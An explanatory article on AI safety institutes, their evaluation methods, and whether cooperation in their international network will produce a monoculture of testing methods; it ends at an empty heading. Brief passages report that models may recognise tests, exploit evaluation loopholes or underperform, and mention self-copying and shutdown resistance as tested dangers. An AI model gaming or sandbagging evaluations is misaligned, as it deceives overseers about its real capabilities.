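# Will cooperation among AI safety institutes produce a monoculture of safety evaluation methods?

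## What are AI safety institutes, and what would a monoculture of their methods be?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models or study the risks those models pose. The UK opened the first in November 2023, and ten jurisdictions have since joined theirs in an international network. Most of these bodies have no legal power over the companies whose models they test, but they have begun to agree on common testing methods. Common methods help governments interpret each other's results and save small institutes from having to develop every method themselves. But in a monoculture, where every institute tests the same way, they may all miss the same danger, just as one blight can destroy a whole crop when farmers sow a single variety.

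### Origins, members and legal standing

The British institute grew out of a government task force on advanced AI. It opened on 2 November 2023, as the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park closed. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called it the world's first. The United States announced its own the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, groups these three together as technical government bodies that centre their work on evaluations, deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and have no regulatory powers. Other governments built on existing bodies. Singapore used a Digital Trust Centre that it had funded since 2022, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, and the European Commission gave the role of safety institute to its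 AI Office, whose original task was to apply the EU's AI Act.

On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of such bodies. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories promised to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. Complementary methods cover different areas, and interoperable ones give results that fit together, so neither term requires the methods to be the same. But they also foresee the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria", which would give many institutes identical tests.

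The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but are not members, and Kenya joined without having signed. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to "drive technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance, and named common best practices for testing among its first priorities. It also planned to develop shared approaches to interpreting test results and to widen access to tools for countries at all levels of development.

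After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. The two best-known institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, a change announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institutes differ greatly in size. The American centre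 receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Most institutes are not regulators. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the British institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and will not be responsible for release decisions. The American centre, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, works in a similar way. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST has announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing models before release.

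The exception is the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task), obtain access to the models for evaluation, and require the makers to reduce a risk. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's alert, WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). It directly oversees only general-purpose models, and national authorities handle other AI systems within their borders (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

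So nine of the ten members can warn about a model, but they cannot block its release or issue a certificate that a shared mistake would invalidate. If their methods all miss the same problem, the model is released without a warning from any government. Outside the EU, a developer or minister may still treat the lack of a warning as reassurance, whatever the founding papers say about it.

### How an evaluation works

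An evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model or system to measure what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Suppose an institute fears that criminals could use a chatbot to defraud bank customers in Kiswahili.

Its staff begin with a threat model, an account of how a property of an AI system could lead to a specific harm. Here the property is the ability to write fluent, persuasive Kiswahili. A fraudster who writes the language badly asks the model for text messages that appear to come from a bank, and some customers reply with their PINs. The staff use this account to decide what to test, so nobody will examine, for example, whether the same system can imitate a bank clerk's voice.

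Next they pick the tasks. They might write 40 requests, each for a message to a different fictional customer. To test an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps), they would also need an environment, such as a mock phone network where the model can send messages and receive replies.

The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that the test shows what the model can do at the level the tester wants to measure. Suppose the model refuses 30 of the 40 plain requests. A tester rewrites them as exercises for training bank staff, gives the model more time to reason, and now gets 35 usable messages. Both results are accurate, but 10 out of 40 is what a careless user would get and 35 out of 40 is what a determined one would, so the tester has to choose between them based on the threat model. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation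 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, covers elicitation as well as defining objectives, choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), setting scoring criteria and keeping logs.

The institute can score messages in three ways. A simple program can check whether a message contains a link and asks for a PIN. Kiswahili speakers can rate how convincing it sounds, which is slow and expensive. Or the institute can use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers, which makes thousands of ratings affordable but adds the judge's own mistakes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in a joint exercise that the Network's members ran in July 2025. A judge that reads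 Kiswahili poorly could mark a dangerous message as harmless, making the tested model look safer than it is.

Finally, the staff report their results. Readers can learn little from a figure like "87.5 percent" unless the report also gives the model's version, the settings, the number of attempts and how often human raters agreed with the judge. Some details should stay private, since publishing the exact wording that got past the model's refusals would help fraudsters. In a blog post that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for being open about purpose and method while withholding hazardous data and successful attacks.

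Evaluations also differ in what they ask, and the fraud case can supply one of each kind.

- A capability test asks whether the model can write a convincing message at all, once the tester has done everything possible to get its best work.
- A safeguard test asks whether refusals and filters hold against someone who is trying to get round them.
- A propensity test asks what the model tends to do unprompted. Given the job of collecting debts, does it pose as a police officer because that works, although nobody told it to?
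- A human-uplift test measures people. Half of a group of volunteers write fraudulent messages with the model's help and half with only a search engine, and the difference between the groups is the uplift.

The answers can differ for the same model. A very capable model gives little uplift if good templates are already on the web, and a model with weak safeguards may have no harmful tendencies of its own. The UK government covered most of this range in 2023, when it listed misuse capabilities, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and the "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. Uplift testing is less settled, and NIST's draft document on how to do it is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

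Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a particular problem for propensity tests, which are meant to show how a model behaves when unobserved and lose their meaning if the model can tell it is being tested. It can also spoil a capability test, if the model recognizes the test and performs worse than it could.

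### Six layers of method

People who say that two institutes "use the same methods" may mean different things, because evaluation has six parts, or layers, that institutes can share separately.

Reporting rules govern what an evaluator discloses about a test, while protocols govern how the evaluator carries it out, including how to choose a benchmark, how many times to run each task, and how much effort to put into elicitation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft protocol for tests that a computer can run and score without a person. Evaluation software feeds tasks to the model and records the answers. The best-known example is Inspect, which the British institute built and gives away. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that Inspect spreads evaluation capacity across countries even where they share no authority.

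Test items are the questions, and environments are the mock computers or phone networks in which agents work. Threat models, as in the fraud case, determine which questions are worth writing. The last layer, suppliers, covers what an institute gets from outside: judge models, contractors who write tasks, and staff, who may all have trained in the same few laboratories.

Sharing at one layer implies little about sharing at the next. Two institutes could both run their tests in Inspect and fill in the same reporting template, but test for different dangers. The first might work from the British list of 2023 and check whether a model can copy itself to another computer and resist attempts to shut it down. The second might work from the American centre's current mandate and look for hidden backdoors in models from rival countries. Their reports would have the same headings, log files and error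 bars, and an outsider might well think the institutes took the same approach. Yet they would have mostly different blind spots, because the second institute's tests would pass a model that copies itself and the first's would pass a model with a backdoor.

The opposite also happens, and it is harder to see from outside. In the 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought a regional danger into a common test. But Adan and colleagues found that a lead institute ran those tasks and that the scoring used the lead's instruments. In their terms, Kenya had "content authority", the power to add tasks or languages inside a framework that others have set, but not "framework authority", the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. Counting who wrote the tasks would suggest diversity, but any fault in the scoring would have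 affected Kenyan and non-Kenyan tasks alike.

### What would count as a monoculture

A monoculture is a state in which most testers depend on the same method at one or more layers, so that one flaw affects them all. It is defined by this shared dependence, not by matching results. Two institutes that reach the same score by separate methods have confirmed each other's work, but if they used the same test items, software and judge, they have in effect repeated one measurement.

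The risk of a monoculture is a correlated blind spot, which is a danger that several testers miss together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose each of two institutes would miss a certain danger 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases. If they use one method and share all its errors, both miss it in 20 percent of cases, and the second institute catches nothing the first missed. If each institute misses the danger with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, that chance is 12 percent, three times the figure for independent errors.

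Institutes' misses can be correlated even when they share no method, because some dangers are hard for everyone to find. A joint miss is therefore weak evidence of monoculture until somebody traces it to a common cause. The form that cause would take depends on the layer.

| Layer | What testers would miss together | Evidence for a monoculture | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | A weakness in the tests that no report has a place for, such as too few attempts | Most institutes follow one template and omit the same facts | Institutes disclose different facts, or go beyond the template |
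| Protocols | Behaviour that appears only after longer runs or harder elicitation than the procedure asks for | Most institutes stop at the same limit | Institutes test one model by different procedures and compare results |
| Software | A danger that a bug or a default setting hides | Most results come from one program with its defaults unchanged | Some institute repeats the test in a program written separately |
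| Test items and environments | An ability that the items do not sample, or conduct that a model changes when it recognises the setting | The same items stand behind most institutes' findings | Institutes hold private items and publish where the scores diverge |
| Threat models | A whole class of harm that nobody set out to look for | The institutes' lists match, and so do the gaps in them | Several institutes test for dangers absent from the common list |
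| Suppliers | The errors of one judge model, contractor or school of training | Most institutes rely on the same judge or hire from the same few places | Institutes use different judges and check them against people in each language |

Some rows are more serious than others. If all ten institutes leave the number of attempts out of their reports, the reports are less informative, but the tests may still have caught the danger, and someone can add the number later from the logs. It is worse if all ten lack a threat model for some harm, because nobody will have tested for it and there will be no logs to check. Shared software falls between these two. A bug in it can corrupt every result at once, but a program that many people use and can inspect also has more people to find the bug.

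"Most testers" should also be measured by counting test runs rather than governments, since several governments may rely on one institute's run. If only a few of ten members run the models and the others read the output, there are fewer than ten independent tests. Adan and colleagues found no record that either Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the Network's three published joint exercises.

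Signing a common document is also weak evidence of a monoculture by itself, since an institute can endorse a protocol and then ignore it, or follow it and run many other tests too. Records of which test items, judge and settings each institute actually used would be better evidence, but they are incomplete. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, as with tests on biological weapons, but some of it is recent and harder to explain. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped appearing, according to ABC News. When an institute tests in private, outsiders cannot tell whether its methods differ from everyone else's.

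## Why do regulators who work together come to resemble one another?

AI safety institutes do much of their testing in private, so the experience of other regulators is one of the better guides to how similar their methods will become. Sociologists have asked since the 1970s why organisations in the same field are so similar, and political scientists have asked the same about governments. Contact between officials explains only part of this similarity, and it seems to affect some parts of their work far more than others.

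### Pressure, imitation and shared training

The best-known answer is in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), by the American sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. They argue that market competition once pushed organisations towards bureaucracy, and that the state and the professions do so now. Once organisations form a recognised field, as hospitals and banking regulators have, their managers' rational attempts to change them paradoxically make them more and more alike. DiMaggio and Powell call this process isomorphism and trace it to three kinds of pressure.

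Coercive pressure comes from organisations that others depend on. It may be a formal order, but often the dependent organisation is simply meeting the expectations of whoever controls the money. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) gives the example of governments that adopt the economic policies attached to International Monetary Fund loans. This pressure should be strongest on the most dependent organisations.

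Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others, and it grows with uncertainty. Organisations with vague goals, or with techniques whose effects they cannot yet judge, look to what others are doing. Holzinger and Knill cite the political scientist Colin Bennett, who observed that governments also imitate more readily and analyse less when a problem seems urgent.

Normative pressure comes from shared training. People who studied the same subject in similar places bring the same idea of what good work is to their employers. Two agencies may then make the same choice even if neither has looked at what the other did.

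AI safety institutes meet all three conditions to some degree. Some depend on others, as Kenya's did in the 2025 joint exercise, and many institute staff may have similar training. Evaluators are still unsure how well test results predict real-world harm.

### Adopting a form without the practice

Organisations can also be alike only in their formal structure. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that an organisation gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival by adopting the structures its society regards as proper, whether or not they help it do its work. For example, a company may open a research unit partly because serious companies are expected to have one.

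Staff have trouble following official procedures because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. The conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, for example. Managers keep the official structure because it brings support, but they let their staff work in other ways. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Organisations in an industry may therefore have nearly the same formal structure but very different daily practices.

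Meyer and Rowan expect this resemblance mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but showing that a school has produced a poorly educated graduate is much harder. An AI safety institute is more like the school, because if it reports that a model has no dangerous capability, years may pass before anyone can tell whether it was right.

Decoupling would make a monoculture less likely, because staff who ignore a shared protocol do not share its blind spots, but it would also make results harder to compare. Decoupling would also be difficult to detect. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled organisations keep inspection to a minimum because a close look would expose the gap between rules and practice, and that their outside supporters often prefer not to look either. They do not regard this as fraud, and note that staff who know the rules do not work often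 cooperate informally to get the job done.

### Learning, copying and coincidence

Political scientists study a related process, diffusion, in which one government's choice of a policy affects whether others choose it. Isomorphism is one possible result of diffusion, but Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that many researchers have treated it as the cause.

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, wanted to know why liberal economic and political institutions had spread to so many countries. They describe four ways in which it could have happened:

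- In coercion, a powerful country, or a body acting for it, changes the costs and benefits that a weaker country faces. Softer versions exist too. If a dominant country settles on one approach, others may fall in with it because everybody needs some common standard.
- Competition works between equals. When one country simplifies its rules to attract investors, its rivals follow for fear of losing business.
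- Learning is a change of belief. Officials see what happened elsewhere and revise their view of what works.
- In emulation, officials copy a policy because it is widespread or respected, without evidence that it works.

Each explanation needs its own kind of evidence. A researcher who suspects coercion has to name the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and show how its pressure reached the weaker country. A researcher who suspects competition has to show that a country reacted to moves by its own competitors, not just that it trades a lot.

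Learning and emulation are very hard to tell apart because in both cases one government adopts a policy and others follow. Suppose ten institutes choose, one after another, between two ways of testing for the same danger. Each runs a small trial that has a 70 percent chance of favouring the better method, and each can see which method the earlier institutes chose but not their trial results. If the first two follow their own trials and both choose method A, the third should choose A even if its own trial favours B, because two trials outweigh one. The third institute's choice therefore reveals nothing about its trial, so the fourth and all later institutes should also choose A. There is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two trials both favour the worse method, in which case all ten institutes adopt it. All of them would have reasoned correctly, but an outsider could not distinguish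 their choices from blind copying.

If the institutes published their trial results as well as their choices, later institutes could see that most trials favoured B and notice the mistake. Learners can also be distinguished from imitators over time. Governments that learn may reject a neighbour's policy, adapt it, or drop it when the results disappoint, while imitators respond to the number and prestige of its adopters. The most informative cases for telling them apart are therefore those in which a popular method did badly.

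Governments can also make similar choices without influencing one another. Holzinger and Knill compare them to people who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Many countries with ageing populations would reform their pensions even if their officials never met. According to Simmons and colleagues, researchers therefore have to rule out independent choice before claiming diffusion.

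How closely regulators resemble one another helps show why they do. Holzinger and Knill expect a common problem to produce only broad similarity unless the countries were already much alike. Nearly everyone reacts to rain, for example, but some people put on a hat and others look for shelter. Similarly, a new generation of AI models might lead any competent institute to test for help with cyberattacks, but it would not lead ten of them to allow each model the same number of attempts or to make the same error in a scoring script.

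### Do networks of officials cause convergence?

Regulators have often formed networks because no higher authority existed to do the work. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* gives banking, securities and competition policy as examples, where national officials set up informal groups to exchange ideas, coordinate enforcement and negotiate standards.

Slaughter argues in *A New World Order* (2004) that networks of regulators build trust and give their members a reason to protect their reputations. In *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* (2004), she argues that even networks that only exchange information promote convergence, and that a body gains authority when it surveys many countries and then offers a code of best practice. She also cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's argument that governments can more easily sign formal agreements once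 their national rules have converged informally. If so, voluntary guidance on AI testing could later become the basis of a binding agreement.

These arguments are mostly about what networks can do. In *What Makes Networks Effective*, Zaring (2009) objected that nobody had explained why some networks succeed and others fail, or even settled what counts as success. A few researchers have tried to measure how networks affect national rules.

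In *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman (2010) examined rules against insider trading (using confidential information to trade shares) in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries whose regulators had direct ties to powerful foreign regulators were more likely to adopt such rules. Members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a forum for spreading good practice, were more likely to go on to enforce them. The second finding suggests that networks can lead to convergence in practice as well as on paper.

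But *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws*, published the same year (2010), explains the spread of the same laws without networks. It argues that governments adopted and enforced them when they had to compete for investment and when electoral rules left them vulnerable to voters judging the economy. The two explanations are compatible, but a researcher who tests only one may attribute the other's effects to it. A government that already means to prosecute insider trading also has more reason to join a forum on securities regulation. Bach and Newman themselves say, in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation* (2014), that the question of who joins a network comes before any question about what happens inside it.

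Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, compared 29 national regulators within a single network, the Committee of European Securities Regulators. They measured how central each regulator was by how often it had served alongside others on the committee's board and working groups. They also measured how much of a voluntary 2003 standard on enforcing financial reporting rules each had turned into compulsory national regulation. By 2006, the more central regulators had adopted more of the standard (coefficient 0.41, standard error 0.18). Most of the others had caught up by 2010, so centrality was associated more with how early regulators adopted the standard than with how much of it they eventually adopted. Adoption of the committee's other standards was less consistent. Austria and Iceland had adopted none of the three standards that Maggetti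 and Gilardi examined, only a less demanding set of guidelines.

Twenty-nine regulators make a small sample, and the central ones were not typical. Most came from older EU members or from newer members with large financial industries, which had their own reasons to move quickly. Maggetti and Gilardi also had no comparison group outside the network. They chose the most developed European network and its most consistently adopted standard, so they regard their result as a likely upper limit. The committee also had a panel that reviewed each member's progress item by item, and a network without such a panel should have less influence on its members.

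*Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) is the most useful study for the question of monoculture because it measured how deep convergence goes. It tracked 40 environmental policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000 and compared all 276 pairs of countries on three points: whether both had the policy, whether both used the same kind of instrument, such as a tax or an emission limit, and how close the settings were, such as the level of the limit. Average similarity across all these items rose from 4 percent in 1970 to 56 percent in 2000. In 2000 it was 65 percent for having the same policies and 61 percent for instruments, but only 33 percent for settings.

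They then estimated how strongly this was associated with binding international rules and with communication. They measured communication by joint membership of 35 international institutions, weighted by length of membership and how much contact each institution offered. Multiplying their coefficients by the typical spread in the data (one standard deviation, except for EU membership) gives these figures, in percentage points of added similarity per decade.

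| What a pair of countries shared | Having the same policies | Having the same settings |
|---|---|---|
| More communication through international institutions | +6.4 | −2.1 |
| More joint entry into institutions with binding rules | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| EU membership | +3.3 | +4.1 |

There is no sign that regular contact between officials brings their policy settings closer together. The figure is negative but only weakly significant, so it would be rash to conclude that contact drives settings apart. Contact seems to lead officials to agree on what needs a policy, while binding rules also bring the settings closer.

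This study is harder to apply to a voluntary network because the effect of communication was too small to distinguish from zero where no binding international standard existed. The effect was larger for policies that international law required of some countries, and Holzinger and colleagues suggest that countries not yet in the EU were copying well-known EU rules. In a counterexample they report, limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water converged and became stricter although no international rule required it. According to case studies, much of this was due to exchange of information. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's limits.

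Holzinger and colleagues could not separate learning from emulation because they measured contact, not what officials did with it. They also recorded laws and programmes but not how governments carried them out, so their data cannot show decoupling between policy and practice. Another objection is selection, meaning that countries may join the same institutions because their policies are already alike. Holzinger and colleagues fairly reply that countries do not join the UN because their environmental policies are alike. They admit that the objection is stronger for single-issue treaties, and the institutes' Network deals with a single issue.

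All three studies measured rules or their enforcement. None examined whether regulators who had converged also began to make the same mistakes.

### Predictions for the AI safety institutes

An institute depends mainly on its own government, which pays its staff and can rewrite its mandate. Coercive pressure should therefore act most strongly on threat models and keep them different, because the Network's ten members answer to ten different authorities. Their threat models would converge if those authorities came to fear the same things. Small institutes also depend on larger ones to run tests for them, and this pressure favours uniformity because whoever runs a test tends to supply the items and the scoring.

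Uncertainty should lead institutes to copy one another's protocols and software. As long as nobody can prove which way of eliciting a model's abilities is best, it is reasonable to copy a respected institute, and using a free program such as Inspect costs less than writing another. Holzinger and Knill note that governments with a new policy like to see others adopt it, because they then avoid adapting to somebody else's. This gives the British institute a reason to promote its own tools. The environmental study suggests, however, that without a binding rule, institutes' protocols would share the same steps but still differ in settings such as the number of attempts.

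Shared training should make institutes' reporting rules and choice of suppliers more alike. Staff with similar backgrounds will have similar views of what a good report contains, and a reporting template is easy to adopt, if only in name. They will also tend to trust the same judge models and contractors, though institutes would share some suppliers even without any contact, because they buy from the same market.

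| Layer | Main pressure | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Shared training | Reports become alike sooner than anything else, while some testing behind them stays different | Two years after the guidance of July 2026, members' reports are no more alike than before |
| Protocols | Uncertainty | Institutes follow the same steps with different settings | Settings match as closely as steps, although no binding rule requires it |
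| Software | Uncertainty and cost | The smallest and newest institutes are the first to adopt a large institute's program | Adoption bears no relation to an institute's size or age |
| Test items and environments | Dependence on larger institutes | Small institutes use a lead institute's items, while large ones keep their own | Small institutes mostly write and score their own items, or large ones hold much the same private items |
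| Threat models | Dependence on the institute's own government | Lists of dangers differ and change with national politics | A government changes its priorities, but its institute keeps to a list agreed in the Network |
| Suppliers | Shared training and a common market | Testers inside and outside the Network make similar choices | Members' choices are much more alike than those of comparable outsiders |

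A binding rule could prove the prediction about protocols wrong. According to Holzinger and colleagues, when California tightened its limits on car exhaust, most other American states soon followed to avoid losing the Californian market. If the European AI Office prescribed exact test settings, developers might press other institutes to accept the same ones, and protocols could converge even in their numerical details.

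Similar methods among members would not by themselves show that the Network had caused the similarity. Evaluators in Germany and Italy would make a useful comparison because neither country has its own seat in the Network. The comparison would be imperfect, though, since both countries are in the EU and the European Commission is a member.

If the institutes follow the same pattern as the European securities regulators, those that lead the joint exercises will adopt common methods first and the others some years later. It took seven years for most of the European regulators to adopt the 2003 standard. The Network's first guidance is only a few months old, so some of the current differences between institutes may exist only because some have not yet adopted the common methods.

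## How far have the institutes' testing methods already converged?

The institutes agree on much about how to run and report a test, but on very little about what to test for. Their agreements mostly set out the steps without fixing the numbers. Their joint tests have gone further towards a single method. In 2024 three institutes tested the same model separately and compared results, but by 2025 one institute was running much of the testing for the others.

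### Eight principles and five open questions

In February 2026 the Network's members published eight points of agreement from their San Diego meeting, along with five questions they had not settled. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before building or running it, and state the purpose in the report
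- describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test
- match elicitation to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately, with the elicitation it involved
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
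- estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions, so that results hold outside the test
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

Four of the eight points deal with what goes into a report, which fits the prediction that reporting rules would converge first. But none of the eight contains a number, so one institute could run every task once and another fifty times, and both would comply if they reported how many runs they did.

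The members did not agree, however, on whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", another name for a threat model, so they are a long way from sharing a list of threat models. People at the meeting pointed out that many tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. The members also left open what to prioritise, what to disclose, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. They like report templates in principle, but they have not adopted one or decided how flexible it should be.

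Several members have since answered these questions in a series of posts. Singapore wrote about testing systems and Canada about disclosure. According to UK AISI, France advised evaluators with little money to work out which decision a test will inform, start with a light test, and go deeper only if it finds something. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office also contributed to the series, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's innovation department. Each post carries one member's name, and nothing obliges the other members to follow it.

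The American centre did much to shape the points of agreement. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the list appeared, it released NIST AI 800-2, its draft protocol for automated tests. The centre said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts, citing the draft as an example. It added that it takes part in the Network to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government agency has reasons to claim credit at home, so the statement is weak evidence by itself. The Network's later guidance is better evidence, because readers can see what its members borrowed.

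### The guidance of July 2026

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable document it builds on and refers readers to it about ten times. NIST says the American draft has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance has sections on the first two subjects but does not cover the interpretation of results.

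The American centre based its draft partly on its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations, so some practices that ten governments now recommend may have begun in the companies whose models those governments test.

The members also used one another's work. They relied heavily on the British institute for elicitation, and referred readers to a Singaporean starter kit for choosing the number of trials and checking judge models. But all the government publications in their bibliography come from four members: the US, the UK, Singapore and the European Commission.

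The most exact instructions concern data. Evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on different questions from the ones used for the reported score. The members suggest exploring two to five questions by hand, using 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. With 200 questions, an evaluator might read 4 closely, try out prompts on 150 and keep 46 unseen until the end. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, because the number of questions matters more than the share.

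The split is needed because the prompt that scores best during tuning may owe part of its score to luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt would get half of such questions right in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59 percent, and reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about nine points. Testing that prompt on fresh questions would bring the estimate back to about 50 percent.

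The members recommend that evaluators who use a judge model compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators may also use several judges, or several rubrics (written marking schemes), and measure how far the judges agree, but the members set no minimum level of agreement. They also recommend running each item several times, but let the number depend on the evaluator's budget.

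They ask evaluators to keep full logs of what the tested model and the judge did, along with the model's version and provider, the test code's version and all the settings. This is probably the most useful instruction for catching shared errors, because someone can check the logs later.

Advice on scoring could also make evaluators' errors more alike. The members say that prompts and settings may vary between models, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another, but that scoring should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders. This is sensible when one evaluator compares two models. But if ten institutes followed the same rule to compare results with one another, they would all need the same grader and would share its mistakes. Using several graders, as the members also suggest, would reduce the problem.

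The other piece of advice is that evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate large gaps. This is a good way to catch a faulty copy of the model, such as one whose hosting company stores its numbers at lower precision. But it also means that evaluators look hardest for mistakes when their results differ from the developer's, and may not look at all when both have made the same mistake.

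### What the guidance leaves out

The members wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has republished it for the same audience in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). An institute can therefore recommend the guidance without saying whether its own staff follow it.

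It covers only automated evaluations, which are mostly capability tests, and only tests that somebody has already built. The members left out:

- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses
- agents
- propensity tests and human-uplift studies
- tests of professional-level work that only a specialist can assess
- "open-world" evaluations, an emerging kind of test that they treat as a separate field
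- the building of new tests.

For some of these they refer readers to other people's work, to NIST and METR (a research organisation that tests AI models) on agents and to the American think tank RAND on uplift studies. Evaluators may end up with similar methods here too, because they have read the same few documents. UK AISI reported after the Network's meeting in Seoul that members plan to agree on practices for agents next.

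These exclusions limit the risk of a monoculture for now. Many of the dangers that led governments to set up institutes, such as misuse by determined attackers and loss of control, call for tests of safeguards, agents or propensities. The institutes have no common protocol for those tests, so each can still use its own methods.

But an evaluator with little time or money will probably begin with what the guidance does cover. The members warn that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A construct is the thing a test is meant to measure. A program can easily mark a model's answers to a chemistry quiz, but scoring whether the model would help a novice through weeks of laboratory work is much harder. If evaluators choose the quiz for that reason, they may come to treat its score as a measure of the danger. The members therefore want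 evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to combine automated tests with human review.

The members' advice on choosing benchmarks saves work, but it also favours tests that are already popular. They advise evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks, and mention that Inspect and Moonshot come with many installed. They also count it in a benchmark's favour if others have published results on it. However, they recommend varied test items and private questions or answers, which make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test.

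### Agreement outside the Network

Evaluators outside the Network have also been working towards common practices. AI Evaluation Digest, a researchers' newsletter, described the launch of Evals-Consensus in its *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). The project set out to find agreement among people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. Its organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They registered their procedure in advance, which makes it harder to change after seeing the answers.

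According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), by June they had published their first guidance, with a public statement of support from individuals and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. This goes further than the Network's guidance, which does not cover how to construct a test.

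So the Network is not the only reason evaluators are coming to agree. The comparison is imperfect because the same people may take part in both efforts, but it fits the idea that evaluators who share a profession would develop common standards even if governments never met.

Agreement of this kind can also rest on a narrow range of practices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, used a systematic review of evaluation practices to supply material for a Delphi study, but acknowledges that the review method may under-represent emerging or marginal perspectives. Experts who start from a list of well-known practices can agree firmly on them without having considered others.

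### Inspect, Moonshot and the Playbook

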